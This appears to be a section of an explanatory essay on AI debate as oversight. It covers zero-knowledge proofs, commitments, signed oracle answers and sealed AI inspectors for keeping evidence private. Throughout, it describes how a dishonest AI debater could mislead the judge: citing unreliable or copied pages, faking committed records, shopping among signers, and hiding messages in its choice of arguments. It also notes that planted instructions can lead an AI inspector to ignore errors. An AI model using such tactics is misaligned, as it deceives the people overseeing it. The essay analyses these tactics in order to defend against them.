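A debater can also quote a whole page and still mislead the judge if the page is unreliable. The models that Seo, Jeong and colleagues tested often cited unsuitable sources even when answering ordinary questions, and a debater arguing for a false answer would have a reason to look for such sources.

Suppose six pages in the 20-document example come from websites so poor that each page supports the right answer only 55% of the time. Together they give odds of about 3.3 to 1, but a judge who mistakes them for the example's original, better documents would reach 161 to 1. Copying has a similar effect. If there are six good pages but the other five copy the first, the six are worth no more than one, which gives odds of 2.3 to 1. In either case, text matching would verify all six pages.

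Wang and colleagues made each false page in RAMDocs, their collection of conflicting documents, by replacing the correct answer in a real page with a plausible wrong one, so readers could not identify the false pages by their style. Each question had at most two false pages and an average of 3.84 pages supporting a correct answer. Even so, single models reading all the pages did badly, and their accuracy fell further when some correct answers had many more supporting pages than others. A debater who controls the search can create this imbalance deliberately.

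Models in these tests could at least compare a false page with other pages, while an opponent without search can rely only on its memory. That memory may include a website's poor reputation, but it is unlikely to include the fact that six news stories all came from one press release.

The operator can supply some of this information automatically, using software that could label each exhibit with its publisher and date, flag text it shares with other exhibits, and check whether the publisher has issued a correction. These labels would help both the judge and the opponent, without requiring the opponent to read a confidential source. But they would not reveal that a respectable, original and uncorrected page is mistaken. To show that, the opponent usually needs search to find a better source.

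## Whether private evidence can be proved without being shown

A debater may rely on evidence that it can't show to its opponent or the judge. For example, it might argue from confidential medical records that a worker is fit to work at heights. A company's AI might claim that a new molecule passes a set of laboratory tests, but withhold the molecule's structure because it is a trade secret. If a debater could prove its claim without showing the data, the operator would not have to choose between confidentiality and a fair contest. Cryptography makes such proofs possible for some claims and rules them out for others.

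### Zero knowledge and witness hiding

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Alice can tell apart two wines that taste identical to Bob. Bob takes both glasses out of the room, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks her whether he did. If the wines were the same, she would have to guess, and she would get 20 answers in a row right only about once in a million tries. After 20 right answers, Bob is convinced that the wines differ, but he still doesn't know how she tells them apart.

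Bob could have written out the whole conversation himself, because he knew the right answer each time. Cryptographers use this idea as the formal test of zero knowledge. Whoever checks the proof must be able to produce a convincing imitation of the exchange without the secret.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the statement is public, the secret is private, and the proof establishes that the secret satisfies the statement. For example, the statement might be that a patient's last ten blood pressure readings average less than 140, and the secret would be the readings.

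Witness hiding is a weaker aim, under which the judge may learn something about the secret, but not enough to recover all of it or to find another secret that would support the same claim. For example, the judge might learn a molecule's weight but not its structure. This could satisfy a drug company, but it does little to protect a patient if the part that leaks is a diagnosis.

### Why some claims cannot be proved privately

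In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, published in October 2026, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız prove that even witness hiding is impossible for some claims that depend on an oracle. They use a very large table in which each row is a candidate secret, such as a possible molecule, and each column is a test. Each result is a pass or a fail, chosen at random. The debater claims that some row passes every test, and the debater's secret is that row's label. Anyone can look up a result, but only by giving the row's label, just as a laboratory can't test a molecule without a sample.

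If there are *m* tests, the table has 2<sup>*m*</sup> rows, so on average one row passes every test. With 100 tests, a judge that tried a billion rows a second for a century would have about a 1 in 400 billion chance of finding that row, so a judge that ends up knowing it must have learned it from the debater.

A version with three tests has only eight rows, which is enough to show how the proof works.

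| Candidate | Real results | Results the cheat pretends to have |
|---|---|---|
| A | pass, fail, pass | pass, fail, pass |
| B | fail, fail, pass | fail, fail, pass |
| C | pass, pass, fail | pass, pass, fail |
| D | fail, pass, fail | fail, pass, fail |
| E | fail, pass, pass | **pass, pass, pass** |
| F | pass, fail, fail | pass, fail, fail |
| G | fail, fail, fail | fail, fail, fail |
| H | pass, pass, fail | pass, pass, fail |

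No row passes every test, so the claim is false. A cheating debater picks row E at random and pretends that it passed. It then follows the method an honest debater would use if row E had passed, and sends exactly the same messages.

If the judge never looks up row E, it receives the same messages and test results whether the claim is true or false. It must then give the same verdict in both cases, and one will be wrong. A reliable judge therefore has to look up row E, which requires knowing the label. The label is the secret, so an honest debater with a true claim can convince this judge only by revealing it.

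Chiesa and colleagues also measure the conflict by adding three shares of all random tables of a given size. These are the share in which the judge rejects a true claim, the share in which it accepts a false one, and the share in which someone with the judge's records can recover a passing row. For large tables, the sum is at least 0.36, so if the judge makes each kind of mistake in 1% of tables, the secret leaks in at least 34%. The proof includes only leaks from tables with exactly one passing row, which make up about 37% of all tables, so the secret leaks in more than 90% of those.

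The result holds even if the judge and the debater can work for far longer than it would take to check the claim if the secret were known.

### Why a second debater does not help

Chiesa and colleagues show that having an opponent does not help a debater keep evidence private, even though debate lets a judge quickly check some long computations that a single debater could not prove to it quickly. If both debaters hold the evidence, either one may be dishonest and can send it to the judge. If only one debater holds it, the evidence has to stay hidden from the opponent and the judge together, because they may cooperate.

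A judge can simulate an opponent that needs only modest computation, as the discussion of consultancy explained. A larger judge could do this and then give the original judge's verdict. It would accept true claims, because an honest debater can convince the original judge against any opponent, and reject false ones, because an honest opponent can defeat any cheat. It would know exactly what the opponent and the original judge together know. If the debate kept the secret from both of them, the larger judge would have received a private proof from a single debater, which the table shows to be impossible.

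The argument covers only opponents of this kind, and it assumes that debaters can send any message they like. The case in which both debaters hold the secret therefore does not cover situations where an operator restricts what an opponent may tell the judge. Sealed disclosure depends on such a restriction.

### Claims that a debater can still prove privately

The result means that no method can privately prove every claim that depends on an outside oracle, though particular claims may still be provable. Chiesa and colleagues chose the test results at random so that no row would reveal anything about another, but similar molecules often behave alike. Privacy is also easy when the question to the oracle doesn't contain the secret. For example, if a worker's fitness depends on whether he weighs less than his harness can hold, the judge can look up the harness's limit without learning his weight.

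The result also does not cover claims that need no oracle. Once a document is fixed, a debater with enough computing power can privately prove the outcome of any ordinary computation on it, such as a search for a word or an average of some readings.

The debater can use a hash commitment to make later changes to the document detectable. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, and finding two files with the same code is practically impossible. Before the debate, the debater combines the document with a long random number, hashes the combination and publishes the code. If it later changes the document, the new code won't match the published one.

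The random number stops other people from guessing what is in the file. Suppose a file contained only a date of birth from the past hundred years and one of eight blood types. It would have about 290,000 possible versions. Without the random number, a computer could calculate the code for each version in a moment and see which one matched.

After the debater has committed to the file, the opponent can choose a question about it, and the debater can prove that its answer is correct. ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), applies this method to AI companies. A company first commits to its model and training data, and auditors then ask for the result of any function they choose. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *zkLLMPoT* that the order matters in their own design because a company that saw the test first could adjust its model to pass. In a debate, the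 method would let an opponent without access test a document it has never read.

Verified quotes offered a similar check, but the operator's software had to read the hospital's file. A debater can generate a zero-knowledge proof without anyone else having to read the file.

Proving an answer without showing the evidence takes computation, and the amount depends heavily on the question. An average of ten readings takes little computation to prove, but the output of a large AI model takes much more. Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations they covered. Checking a proof took less than half a second for a text of 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, but a medical file may be hundreds of times longer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing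 the Model* (2026) describes such proofs as too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters.

If proofs of AI models' outputs took less computation, debaters could prove a wider range of claims privately. Unlike a physician's judgement, which is an outside oracle, the output of a fixed AI model is an ordinary computation. The debaters could agree that the worker counts as fit if a certain model classifies him as fit from the committed records. The debater who holds the records could then prove the model's output without showing them. This would avoid the impossibility result by changing the claim, and the judge would have to decide whether the model's classification was good enough.

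### What a commitment does not show

A commitment proves that the debater had a particular file by a certain time and hasn't changed it since, but not where the file came from. A dishonest debater can write a fake medical record, commit to it and then give valid proofs about what it contains. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) makes the same point about training data, whose authenticity has to be established by outside authentication, trusted sources or further proofs.

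For medical records, the hospital could sign each file on creation. The debater would then prove that the committed file has the hospital's signature as well as the claimed content. The debater could still commit to nine signed files and leave out a tenth. The hospital could prevent this by signing a list of everything it holds on the patient.

A debater could also commit to several versions of a file and use whichever suits the opponent's question. The operator should therefore accept only one commitment for each source and record it before anyone asks a question.

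### How signed outputs get round the impossibility

The judge in the table example had to look up the secret row because it had no other way of knowing whether a test result was genuine. Chiesa and colleagues remove that need by having the oracle sign its answers. A signer has a private key for making signatures and publishes a second key for checking them. Anyone can check a signature, but only someone with the private key can make one. The procedure for the secret molecule would have five steps:

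1. The laboratory publishes its checking key.
2. The debater submits the molecule for each test. The laboratory returns the result with a signature covering both the molecule and the result.
3. The debater keeps the full record of molecules, results and signatures to itself.
4. It gives the judge a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a molecule and a record in which every required test has a passing result and every signature is valid.
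5. The judge checks the proof with the laboratory's public key, without asking the laboratory anything.

The debater can't hand over the signed record, because the record identifies the molecule. But checking the record is an ordinary computation that needs no oracle, so existing zero-knowledge methods can prove that the record passes. The cheating debater that pretended row E had passed now fails, because it would need the laboratory's signature on a pass the laboratory never gave.

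In the simple version that Chiesa and colleagues analyse, a cheat has at most about a 3/4 chance of passing one run of the proof, so the judge repeats it. After 128 runs, the chance falls to about 1 in 10<sup>16</sup>. The researchers expect newer proof systems to make the method efficient in practice.

This method does not depend on an honest opponent, but the opponent can still contest the evidence because the list of required tests is public. In the case of the worker at heights, the opponent could object, without seeing the records, that the procedure did not include asking the physician about epilepsy.

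Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, independently developed a related use of signed answers, to keep proofs short rather than to protect privacy. An AI system can update its proof after each step of a long task, and anyone can check the proof later, even if the original source no longer exists. In the earlier example of a research agent whose developers reset its datacentre, such a proof could still be checked after the reset. It would work even where one wrong answer could change the outcome, a case in which a judge cannot rely on sampling the answers.

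### Who signs, and what happens if the signer is wrong

The right signer depends on where the answers come from, and in every case the signer sees the questions.

| Source of answers | Who signs | What the signer sees | What the signature leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Its provider, or trusted hardware that runs it | Every query | Whether the entry is correct |
| Physician | The physician | The relevant medical records | Whether another physician would agree |
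| Laboratory | The laboratory | A sample of the molecule | Whether the test was accurate |

A database also changes over time, so Goldwasser and Kalai suggest including a version number in the query. Otherwise a debater could present last year's entry as current.

The method hides the secret from the opponent and the judge, but the secret's owner has to trust the signer with it. This is reasonable when the signer is a physician who already has access to the records. A drug company may be more reluctant to send its molecule to a laboratory that also works for its competitors.

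A signature proves that the signer gave an answer, but not that the answer is true. If the physician misreads a scan, the debater can produce a valid proof of a false claim. Privacy makes this mistake harder to catch, because neither the opponent nor the judge can see the scan. A stolen signing key would be worse, since the thief could sign any answer.

Debaters can also choose among signers. Suppose the worker is unfit, and each physician independently has a 20% chance of wrongly declaring him fit. A debater that consults ten physicians has an 89% chance of finding at least one who will sign. A proof that hides the records would also hide the unfavourable opinions. Chiesa and colleagues' model excludes this problem because their oracle gives one fixed answer to each question, with the same signature each time. In practice, the operator could name the physician before the debate. Laboratories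 could number their results, and the proof would have to account for every number, so that a debater could not repeat an unreliable test until it gave a favourable result.

A signer, such as a laboratory, might sign only some test results. If the procedure requires every test, the laboratory could stop an honest debater from proving a true claim by refusing to sign one result. If the procedure instead accepts whatever results the debater collected, a dishonest debater can leave out the failed tests. The operator should require a full list of tests and find a laboratory that agrees in advance to sign every result, good or bad.

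### Showing the secret under seal

When no suitable signer exists, the operator can let the opponent read the secret but control what it passes on. This sealed disclosure is easier with AI debaters than with people, who can't be made to forget what they have read. A copy of the opponent could read the medical records inside a closed computing environment, and the operator could delete that copy afterwards.

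Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, set out conditions for using an AI model to answer questions about private information without revealing it. The model must keep no memory of what it reads, only approved outputs may leave, and everyone involved must be able to verify which model and instructions are running. In their simplest example, two people find out who is richer by giving their figures to a model that can reply only "first" or "second". They write that current technology meets these conditions only partly, and that the guarantees depend on how the model behaves rather than on mathematical proof. However, the model can handle loosely worded questions about messy documents, which cryptographic proofs handle badly.

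An opponent under seal can inspect the evidence and find a flaw, but showing the flaw to the judge may reveal the secret. If the worker's records mention a seizure, the opponent can hardly argue that the worker is unfit without disclosing it. The operator could put an AI judge inside the closed environment too and release only the verdict. The secret would then be fairly safe, but nobody outside could read the debate to check the judge for mistakes.

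Releasing an edited transcript is a compromise, but a debater could still hide messages by choosing which accurate arguments to make. Holland and colleagues warn that their defence against this does not make a transcript confidential.

### Sending in an inspector

An inspector reads the secret evidence on the opponent's behalf and reports back in a restricted form. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built an AI inspector for private computer code. It is designed to run in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot look into and that can prove which program it is running. The code's owner first gives the inspector a hash of every file, so that the owner can't change a file during the inspection. An outside party, which in a debate would be the opponent, then sends questions. The inspector searches the files and replies only "true", "false",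 "unsure" or "error".

Each reply carries at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at about 80 bits. Rowstron points out that this is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit key or a model's weights. The limit protects patients much less, because 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion, and a single "true" can reveal that someone has HIV. The owner of medical records would therefore need to approve the subject of each question as well as the number of questions.

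Rowstron tested the system on the published code for 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. When he gave the questioner a randomly chosen wrong paper, the system was asked whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results, and it correctly answered "no" every time. Changing the paper should not have affected the other three questions, such as whether the code was of production quality, but 18 of the 63 answers changed. An opponent should therefore ask about specific facts rather than matters of opinion.

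In another test, the system inspected its own code against a draft of Rowstron's paper. The draft described a limit on the number of questions, and the system correctly reported that the code had no such limit. An opponent without access could use such an inspector to find a missing safeguard or test.

Rowstron only emulated the secure hardware, and the inspector used a remote Gemini model, so Google's servers saw the code. The owner can also plant instructions in the files for the inspector to ignore errors. The hashes and a signed log would preserve evidence of the trick, but the judge might already have given its verdict. Secure hardware does not solve this problem because, as *AI Identity* (2026) observes, it runs whatever code it receives.

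British courts use human inspectors in closed proceedings about national security, where the judge reads secret material that one side may not see. In a dispute over the government's powers to give Apple secret orders, the judges Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) describe a hearing that excluded Apple and two campaign groups while a lawyer instructed by the tribunal argued in support of their interests. In many cases a special advocate does this job, and UK Human Rights Blog's *When can a Closed Material Procedure be used?* (2017) explains that the advocate can't speak to the client again after seeing the material. The UK Supreme Court has linked how well the advocate protects the client to whether the client knows enough about the allegations to instruct the advocate properly, though it notes that later European rulings softened this requirement. An inspector also needs to be independent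 of whoever holds the secrets. In January 2026, government legal staff entered a special advocate's office and took sensitive documents from her safe, according to Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate*.

An AI opponent could send in a copy of itself, which would need no instructions because it would already know the whole case. But the copy would favor its own side, and a dishonest one could answer "false" when the file supports the other debater. A special advocate can be partisan because the judge has also read the file. If the judge in a debate can't read it, the inspector has to be neutral, and the opponent should choose only the questions.

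### Leaving the evidence out

Excluding private evidence protects the secret completely, but how much information the judge loses depends on how reliable the evidence would have been. In the example of 200 debates, reports that nobody could check were true half the time, which was no better than the judge's starting estimate, so excluding them would lose nothing. But if a neutral inspector could answer correctly 90% of the time, its answer would move even odds to 9:1, and excluding the file would lose that information.

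The debater that holds a file should not decide whether it is confidential. If the worker's records show that he has epilepsy, the debater arguing that he is fit would benefit from calling them confidential and having them excluded. The operator could instead let the debater choose between allowing an inspection and accepting a presumption that the file hurts its case. This would be unfair to a debater that has no legal right to allow an inspection, so the operator should decide before the debate which files cannot be inspected and exclude them for both sides.
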